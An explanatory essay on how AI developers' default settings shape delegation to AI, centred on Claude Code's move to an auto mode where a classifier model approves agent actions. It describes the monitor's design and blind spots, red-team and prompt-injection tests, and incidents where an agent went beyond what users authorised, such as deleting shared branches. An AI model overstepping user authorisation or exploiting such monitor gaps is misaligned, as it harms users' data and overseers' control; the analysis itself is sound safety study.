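# How AI developers' default settings shape how much work is delegated to AI

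## What AI developers decide before anyone uses a model

Before anyone uses an AI model, the company that builds it decides which requests the model refuses, when it stops to ask permission, which uses need a human reviewer, and how it connects to other software. Most of these decisions are defaults, the settings or behaviours that apply unless someone changes them. Users can change some defaults with one click, but only the company can change others, and many customers never learn that either kind exists.

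A developer is a company that trains a model and usually sells products that run on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are developers. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or hospital, that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or buying things, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. Delegation means handing an AI system a task and the decisions it involves. The decisions are the important part, because someone who has a model settle a dispute hands over judgement as well as the kind of labour involved in adding up a column of figures.

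Suppose a motor insurer's customer claims $2,000 for a dented door. A clerk used to read the claim, check the policy, look at the photographs, and then pay in full, pay part or refuse. Now she has an AI agent with access to the policy files and the payment system, and she tells it to settle today's claims. What happens to this claim depends on choices that other people made earlier, at four different points.

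### Four levers on one claim

Her instruction leaves almost everything open, including whether the agent should pay anyway, ask her, or write to the customer if the photographs look odd. Without further direction, the model falls back on habits from its training. Developers can shape those habits in many ways, including through the choice of training data and the model's architecture (Frazier, 2026, *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*). *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, and states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". This is the company's description of its own product, and only tests of the model can settle how closely it follows the document.

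Deployers and users can steer a trained model, within limits. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the wishes of Anthropic itself, the deployers who build on its models (which it calls "operators"), and end users. It may also issue extra guidelines on matters such as medical advice or tool integrations, and it wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness. The insurer can write a one-sentence standing instruction to ask before paying more than $1,000, and the clerk can add her own wishes within the limits the insurer sets. The model usually follows such instructions, but nothing forces it to. If the developer has trained it to firmly refuse something, an instruction from the insurer probably won't change that. Undoing the training requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and Anthropic doesn't share Claude's.

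The usage policy, by contrast, is a set of contract terms about what customers may do with the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, explicitly classes the clerk's job, deciding the outcome of an insurance claim, as high-risk. Before the insurer acts on the agent's recommendation, a qualified person with authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it, and the insurer must tell the customer that AI played a part. Where the law permits, the insurer can pay a claim in full without this review, but a reduced payment still requires it. The clerk must therefore review a proposal to pay $1,600 of a $2,000 claim, but not one to pay the whole amount.

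The requirements also do not apply where the model only applies a fixed rule or formula and exercises no judgement about the individual. On that wording, an insurer that reduced its judgement to a formula could automate refusals too.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and list insurance among those areas. They make no exception for decisions in the customer's favour. On a plain reading, the lunchtime payment that Anthropic allows would break OpenAI's rules, and an insurer that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would have to restore human review to a step it had automated.

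Neither the clerk nor her employer can turn off a usage policy. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case, sometimes on written terms, while Anthropic mentions tailored restrictions only for certain government customers. Everyone else can comply, change supplier, or break the rule and risk losing access. Anthropic monitors use and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer, but it can't see the review that happens at the clerk's desk. She leaves much the same trace whether she reads every page or approves four hundred recommendations in an afternoon without reading them.

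The product's own controls come next. An autonomy setting fixes which actions an agent may take without asking, and a permission prompt is the request that appears when it does have to ask. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's possible actions into three tiers: autonomous, advisory (the agent proposes and a human approves) and prohibited. At the insurer, an agent might be allowed to read a policy file autonomously, need approval to send a payment, and be prohibited from editing a customer's bank details. The developer chooses the initial settings. In business products, an administrator can often tighten them or lock them for all staff, and the clerk can change whatever the administrator has left unlocked. Changing a setting is the easiest override of all, usually taking a click or two, and the clerk is most tempted to do it on a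 busy day. Automatic approval in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is one such setting.

These decisions can be hard to find, even when they are easy to change. Arora and colleagues complain that development teams bury them in prompts, tool descriptions and the rules that govern the running software, instead of writing them down as requirements that somebody can inspect. They don't say how often this happens. If they are right, the insurer's manager may have no single page that lists what the agent is allowed to do.

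Finally, the agent needs a way to reach the payment system. A protocol is a shared format through which an agent finds and calls outside tools, and it can include rules about human approval, as the Model Context Protocol does. The programmer who builds the connection can override these rules. If a rule is only a recommendation, the programmer can ignore it without consequence, and the clerk may never know that anyone recommended an approval prompt. An administrator can disconnect a tool altogether, but then loses its functions.

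The levers also differ in what they can prevent. Suppose the agent is about to send a reduced payment of $1,600 that nobody has reviewed. Good training makes this less likely. A permission prompt, in the product or in the software that connects it to the bank, holds the payment until somebody clicks to approve it. The usage policy can't stop the payment, but makes it a breach of contract, which somebody has to discover later. A developer can therefore have a strict policy and a permissive product, and the clerk will mostly encounter the product's permissive settings rather than the policy's strict rules.

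### From operator to observer

Autonomy settings are easier to compare with a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a five-level scale that measures autonomy by what remains for the user to do. Its example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The five levels look roughly like this when applied to the claims desk.

| Level | The clerk's role | How the claim proceeds | What the clerk can still do |
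|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She works the claim and calls on the agent for a summary or a clause | Everything; the agent acts only at her request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent reads the file while she assesses the damage | Edit its work or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the claim, and asks for her views along the way | Pause it and request changes, perhaps without any means of taking over |
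| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and asks her to sign off the payment | Approve, reject, and choose beforehand which actions need her |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays or refuses, and she can read the log | Shut it down |

On this scale, Anthropic's rule on claims limits refusals that involve the model's judgement to level 4 and allows full payments at level 5.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can build an agent at any of the five levels using the same model, tools and working environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry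 it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. Removing the claims agent's access to the payment system therefore lowers its agency, whereas making it ask before acting lowers its autonomy.

Autonomy does seem to be a design choice distinct from capability, which undercuts the idea that better models automatically lead to more delegation. In practice the two are hard to separate, since few insurers would give level 5 autonomy to an agent that misreads a third of their policies. The test that Feng and colleagues suggest also conflates them. An evaluator has the agent attempt tasks alone, then adds human help in stages until it reaches a chosen score, and the help it needed determines its level. But an agent working alone could get the same low score because it is bad at the job or because its developers built it to wait for approval.

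The same paper leaves open the question of how to keep Level 4 approvers from rubber-stamping. If the clerk clicks without reading, the customer with the dented door gets little more protection than if she were only an observer.

### Why small handovers might add up

One clerk who hands an afternoon's decisions to AI changes very little. The larger worry is the combined effect of many people doing the same, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is the best-known statement of it. The paper starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human work and thought to run. An insurer, for example, needs clerks, who can object, leak information, strike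 or quietly approve a deserving widow's claim.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. The damage then spreads, because economic power brings political influence, which protects economic power. If several systems drift away from human interests at once, people could end up, perhaps irreversibly, unable to command resources or affect what happens to them. This could happen without any AI system plotting it, because firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up.

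They expect rules like those in the usage policies to serve mostly as stopgaps, because mandatory oversight sacrifices value, and the more it sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) restates the core argument more cautiously. Each handover to AI could be reasonable, yet together they could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. The result counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have also permanently lost any realistic way to regain that influence.

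*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described "very rough" essay, raises a serious objection. If AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue what the people in charge of them want, wages may vanish, but humans would still own the capital and receive the income from it. Governments could tax whatever the AI systems earn. The heads of states and AI companies would have truthful advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and every reason to listen. The likely result is therefore extreme concentration of power in a few human hands, which is bad but different from everyone losing power. The essay offers a guess that disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing over control is bad, on the grounds that people are selfish and often incompetent, and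 that refusing to let a better decision-maker decide could be a grave mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the point about taxes by arguing that people who live on state support, and no longer fund the state through their work, lose one of their main sources of influence over it. This is a good reply where ordinary citizens are concerned, but it does much less to show how the people at the top would lose power too, so that part of the objection stands. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that scenarios of this type include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that counters it, such as organised opposition and open conflict. For example, customers do complain when a machine refuses them, and regulators sometimes respond.

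The objection about concentrated power also applies to default settings. If the danger is that a few people end up deciding for everyone else, then a handful of companies choosing how much the world's clerks delegate is already a small instance of it. And if handing work over to good systems is often wise, a default that requires a human signature on every claim also has a downside, because customers wait longer for their money.

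How much weight to give developers' default settings depends on three open questions. The first is whether the defaults change what people and firms delegate to AI, or whether they would have delegated the same work anyway. The second is how the effect of the defaults weakens as users tire of prompts, competitors loosen their own settings and model weights become public. The third is who should set the defaults, since they can affect people who had no say in them. An insurer's customer, for example, chooses neither the insurer's AI supplier nor the supplier's rules.

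## Claude Code: from asking before each action to automatic approval

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the programmer's own machine, so a mistake can delete a week of unsaved work or wipe a customer database. As a safeguard, Anthropic originally required the programmer's approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's March 2026 post *Auto mode for Claude Code* called these default permissions "purposefully conservative." New sessions now start in auto mode, where a second AI model approves or blocks risky actions and the programmer sees few prompts.

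On Feng and colleagues' scale, the programmer's role has moved from approver to close to observer. The same model can run in either mode, so Anthropic raised the agent's autonomy by changing only a product setting. This makes Claude Code a good case for studying whether a default changes what people delegate or only matches what they were already doing.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began in March as a preview that customers on the Team plan, a subscription for organisations, had to switch on. *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it had reached the Pro plan, an individual subscription. In the first week of June, Anthropic opened it to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. At that point, everyone still started in Manual mode, which asks before each action, unless they chose otherwise.

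Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for running the second model. For the time being, Enterprise customers kept the old default so that their administrators could review the change. So did customers who used a cloud provider or the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model.

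About six weeks later, an update on 25 September made auto mode the default on every plan, according to timwei's (2026) tutorial *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*. Anthropic's manual page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends the setting to many people who are not programmers.

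Some sessions still start in Manual. According to a September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, these include unattended runs launched by a script and agents that customers build with Anthropic's development kit. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a terminal session also starts in Manual if the project's own settings file specifies bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. People who had already picked their own starting mode keep it, although Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

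Administrators can set the mode in which everyone's terminal sessions start, which leaves staff free to switch to auto mode afterwards, or they can remove auto mode so that nobody can select it. They can also keep auto mode but add exceptions, such as requiring a prompt before Claude sends code to a shared repository. Anthropic warns that an employee's own "allow" entry can override an organisation's softer blocking rules, and it recommends an outright ban in the central settings for anything that must never happen. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely, in which case sessions start in Manual.

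The product also makes it easy to leave Manual. According to Anthropic's September page, a programmer who gets a prompt about a shell command can answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". When Claude presents a plan, the first option for accepting it continues in auto mode. Both options appear when the programmer wants to get on with the work. A single keystroke, Shift+Tab, switches back, but the programmer has to think of it. Vonk, who had chosen auto mode in June, still wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the August change was different, because a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

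### What the second model checks

Claude Code has six modes in all.

| Mode | What Claude does without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads project files and takes a few other harmless actions | The user approves or rejects most of them |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | The user approves or rejects them |
| Plan | Reads, explores and writes a plan | Edits normally wait until the user accepts the plan |
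| Auto | Everything, subject to background checks | A second model blocks what it judges unsafe |
| Don't ask | Reads project files and uses tools approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no checks | A few actions, such as certain deletions, still bring up a prompt |

The second model in auto mode is a classifier, which only sorts actions into allowed and blocked. By default, it is Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Code first applies any rules the user or employer has written. It then lets Claude read files and edit most files inside the project without review, because the programmer can inspect the edits later. The classifier checks the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests.

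Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from March, describes the classifier's two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second reasons through the case more slowly before deciding. At both stages, the classifier reads the user's messages and the commands Claude proposes to run. It doesn't read Claude's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. It also doesn't read the contents of files and web pages, so hostile text in them can't reach it.

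The difficult part is working out what the user has authorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it deleted branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode is supposed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion was permanent. The classifier will usually allow an action if the user names it exactly. It also treats limits the user sets in conversation, such as "don't push", as binding. However, it rereads these limits from the transcript each time, so they can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, and only a written rule is sure to last.

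When the classifier blocks an action, Claude is notified and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can't change these thresholds. This fallback lets a person review actions that the classifier has stopped, but it doesn't catch dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, because those don't trigger a prompt.

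### Approval fatigue

Anthropic justifies the change mainly by approval fatigue, meaning that people shown many permission prompts tend to stop reading them. In March it reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August they accepted 97%, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Anthropic infers that users scrutinise Claude's proposals when the question seems worth their attention and click through the rest.

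The comparison is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive reviewer should also approve nearly all of them. The classifier, which doesn't tire, blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a command, because a programmer who turns down a plan is often just telling Claude to do the job another way.

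Users' choice of settings is more persuasive evidence than an approval rate because it shows what people did and needs much less interpretation, though the figures come from Anthropic and concern its own product. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, with practically all checks off. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule of their own that let certain shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A large share of users had switched off part of the old default long before Anthropic replaced it.

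Auto mode is stricter than bypass mode and looser than careful manual review, so whether it makes someone safer depends on how they worked before. A new default changes the mode only for people who haven't chosen one themselves. A programmer who has set bypass as the starting mode keeps it by declining one offer to switch, and launching a session with the bypass option always overrides the default. The new default therefore helps bypass users least, though they had the least protection. It does help people who stayed in Manual but wrote themselves broad exceptions, because auto mode suspends any exception that would let almost any command run.

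### Was the human reviewer any good?

Anthropic's main experiment compared people with the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

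The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Another 110 got past both. Testers also caught a smaller share as sessions went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when fresh, so fatigue explains only the additional misses that came later. Perhaps many of them couldn't recognise a dangerous command or didn't much care what happened to a test machine. They weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt.

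This surely exaggerates the gap between people and the classifier, but the gap is probably real. Real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. An expert who reads slowly might manage that, but it is hard to believe the average user would, given how many had arranged not to see the prompts at all.

The second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

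I would not lean on this gap as heavily as on the experiment.

The 6.3% is a share of flagged manual sessions, not of all manual sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than in Manual, that alone would lower the auto mode percentage. Auto mode was also optional in those months, so its users had chosen it and may have been more skilled or had safer projects. Many users had also written their own exceptions, so a harmful command in a Manual session may have run without anyone seeing it first.

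Anthropic's least favourable figure, from March, is that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so an attentive person did catch some of them. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

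Researchers outside the company have also found misses. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed a command the user had requested, and the command destroyed some of the user's code or data as a side effect.

Anthropic also paid for tests against deliberate attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, built synthetic attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate across them fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret for the retest, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples. The attacks were harsher than ordinary use, so the 7% is a poor guide to how often the classifier errs day to day.

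A second firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to try to take over the agent. The test included OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, which has an Auto-review mode and a less restricted Full Access mode. The firm made 720 attempts against each model in each setting.

| Agent and mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
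| Claude Code, bypass permissions (average) | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% |

The table is stronger evidence for Claude's training than for auto mode. With the checks off, roughly two attacks in 2,160 succeeded against the Claude models, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. In Codex, the choice of mode made a much larger difference. The comparison between companies needs some caution because Anthropic commissioned it, the test left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

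Anthropic gains from the new default whether or not it is safer. The company reports that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours, and longer runs use more of what Anthropic sells. It also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The people who opted in early were probably keener and busier users, so the 25% may partly reflect who they were.

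### How people behaved under the old default

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, just before auto mode was introduced, is Anthropic's fullest account of how much freedom people give the agent. It draws on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the API. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so the study shows how far people moved away from that cautious setting on their own.

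Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval, with no manual approval of any action. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust growing with experience, but acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. Another possible explanation is that people who dislike working with an agent tend to stop before their 750th session, so those who remain would be more trusting on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

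Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted about 5% of turns, and this rose to about 9% with more experience. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving actions in advance to actively monitoring them. That is plausible, since someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and they still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

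The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise showed no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

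The experience of Anthropic's own staff was consistent with this. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Anthropic's employees are not typical users, and a model judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

Claude also often stopped work to ask a question, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause, and these were the most common.

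| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
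| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only about a tenth of Claude's stops were requests for approval. More often, Claude stopped to ask which approach to take, which gave the user a substantive decision to make. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight and urged other developers to train for them. Yet auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them, according to the September manual. The new default therefore hands over to Claude some choices between approaches that programmers used to make, as well as the approval of individual actions.

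The API data cover a wider range of uses, though software engineering still made up nearly half. Anthropic examined about a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent. Some human involvement showed in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

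Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits on what was visible in the calls. A customer might also review the results later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. The gap between simple and complex tasks is probably more reliable than either percentage, and it fits the difficulty of approving each step when there are hundreds.

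On this basis, Anthropic advised policymakers that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later experiment with paid testers gives that advice some support. The advice also suited Anthropic, because such a rule would have prohibited the default that the company introduced six months later.

### What the switch changed

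*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, reports that across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This is the most direct measure of the effect on delegation, but much of the increase comes from removing the approval prompts, which were themselves interruptions. The figure doesn't show that people delegate nine times as much work, or harder work.

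Some users would have delegated anyway. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had started building a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. He dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode. For users like him, and for the quarter of sessions already in bypass mode, the August change mostly formalized what was already happening.

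The February study suggests that they were not the majority. Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions did not run on full auto-approval while the default was to ask. A new default could affect those sessions most, and research on stickiness, the tendency to keep whatever setting one is given, suggests that many of these users will stay in auto mode. Knowing how many switch back to Manual would help test this, but Anthropic published its August figures a week before the change, so they don't include that number.

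Employers can also make the choice for their staff. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, does not let auto mode approve his messages to other people, such as emails. Zhou likewise goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto does so for work on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they are unlikely to be its harshest critics, but they still approve actions themselves when a mistake would affect other people.

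They are also engineers who know where the settings are, which many users of the Claude apps presumably don't. Those apps began to get the same default in late October. Anthropic says it tested auto mode internally and with outside attackers before extending it, but the safety figures it published with the change come only from Claude Code.

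## What experiments on defaults predict for autonomy settings

Economists have long studied how many people stay with a setting that somebody else picked, and the best evidence comes from retirement saving. The best-known study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), used records from a large American company that offered a 401(k), a workplace retirement account that takes contributions straight from pay. Employees originally had to sign up. In April 1998 the company began enrolling new recruits automatically, at 3% of pay, unless they opted out or picked another rate. The company did not change its matching payments.

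Madrian and Shea compared people who joined in the year before the change with people who joined in the year after, at a similar length of service. In the earlier group, 37% were saving, compared with 86% in the later group. About three-quarters of the later savers were paying in exactly the default 3%, a rate that few earlier recruits had chosen. The default brought in people who would not yet have been saving, but some others would probably have saved more without it.

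### Why people keep what they are given

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three mechanisms by which defaults affect choices. The first is ease, because keeping a preset option saves effort. The second is endorsement, because people may take the preset as advice from whoever set it. The third is endowment, which occurs once the preset feels like the status quo. People then judge the alternatives against it, and giving it up feels like a loss.

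Three effects of defaults could keep people in Claude Code's auto mode. Staying in it takes no effort. A newcomer may also assume that Anthropic, which knows the model best, wouldn't start people in a mode it thought unsafe. And someone who subscribed to Pro in September has never worked with an approval prompt before every command, so Manual mode looks like an extra burden. Someone who started in 2025 may instead see auto mode as the loss of a safeguard.

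Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, presetting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, and by about 27 percentage points in studies of yes-or-no choices. Results varied widely: defaults clearly raised uptake in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and reduced it in two. Effects were larger for consumer choices and seemed smaller for environmental ones.

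To find out which mechanisms mattered, the researchers had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults that looked like advice or like the status quo had larger effects, while ease of switching made no detectable difference. But the studies hardly varied how hard it was to switch, whereas real institutions often change this. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

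Other evidence suggests that effort does matter. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) estimates that making an option inconvenient has an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, slightly more than its estimate of 0.58 for defaults. The 0.67 is based on only five results, however, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19. In *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found that automatically enrolling low-paid workers in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most people opted out. The default had less influence where opting out was easy, and more among people who didn't know whether they were enrolled.

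Leaving auto mode is about as easy as opting out can be. If the German pattern applies here, how many users stay in auto mode depends heavily on how many know which mode they are in.

### Smaller effects outside the journals

Published experiments may exaggerate the effects of defaults, because journals prefer striking results. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, tested this for nudges, which change how a choice is presented without changing the options or prices. They collected every trial that two American government teams had run and analyzed 126 of them, covering 23 million people. The average nudge in those trials raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar papers from academic journals.

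The academic trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per treatment against 10,006 in the government trials. A small trial usually produces a significant result only if the true effect is large or chance inflates the measured one. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap in average effects. The statistics blog Data Colada also raised doubts about an academic study of organic banana sales, and calculated that dropping it would cut the academic trials' average effect from 8.7 to 6.4.

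The 1.4-point figure is a poor estimate of the effect of changing an autonomy setting. DellaVigna and Linos left changes of default out of their main analysis, partly because the government teams had only one such trial, and they note that defaults tend to have larger effects than the letters and reminders they did study.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Correcting for unpublished results reduced the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They called the evidence for this group undecided. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also found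 averages close to zero in the same data, but named defaults as an exception.

Much of the evidence for the exception comes from one meta-analysis, by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Szaszi and colleagues cite it, and so do DellaVigna and Linos. Its tests suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing from the literature. But at least one of those tests is unreliable when results vary as widely as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about the tests.

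Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to averaging the effects of different nudges. The corrected models that put the mean near zero also imply a wide spread around it, so some nudges work well and others do nothing or backfire. The objection is sound, but it doesn't help forecast the effect of a particular setting. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that researchers and practitioners cannot yet reliably forecast effects in a new setting.

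The evidence on retirement saving is stronger, because economists have repeated the basic finding on payroll data from many employers. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and found the usual increase in participation and contributions at 12 months, but much of the gain had disappeared by 36 months.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 people who joined one of nine firms in the year after it began an automatic savings policy with 55,937 who joined in the year before. The usual methods would have estimated that the policy raised long-run saving by 2.6% of income, but the paper's fullest estimate was 0.6%.

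Some of the reasons automatic enrolment raises savings less over time than it first appears to have no counterpart in AI. Workers cash out 42% of their balances when they leave a job, and many leave before they have earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. But another reason does apply to AI. People who started without automatic enrolment raised their contributions on their own, which closed much of the gap in savings. Programmers who started in Manual did something similar when they wrote their own rules to let commands run without approval. If someone measures the effect of the new default in the first few weeks, part of the apparent effect will be delegation that would have happened within a year anyway.

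### One refusal against a hundred prompts

The main difference between savings defaults and autonomy settings is how often a choice takes effort. A worker who doesn't want to save opts out only once, while a programmer who stays in Manual has to answer every approval prompt. Users should therefore abandon an "ask first" default faster than an "act freely" one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer needs two minutes to find the autonomy setting and decide whether to trust it, and that each permission prompt takes five seconds. After 24 prompts, the interruptions have taken as long as changing the setting would have. The more prompts the programmer still expects, the stronger the reason to change it. Somebody who would prefer Manual but starts in auto mode doesn't lose time to these prompts, and also doesn't see them as reminders that another mode exists.

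Switching out of Manual probably takes less than two minutes, since the prompt can include an option to switch. By contrast, Choukhmane's model fits workers' behaviour if changing a retirement contribution feels like losing about $250.

Most research on defaults can't test the asymmetry because it has studied choices that require no substantial effort afterwards. *Defaults and effortful tasks* (2023) notes that the evidence for strong default effects comes from such choices. Auto mode is a choice of this kind, but Manual requires substantial effort from the user after it is set.

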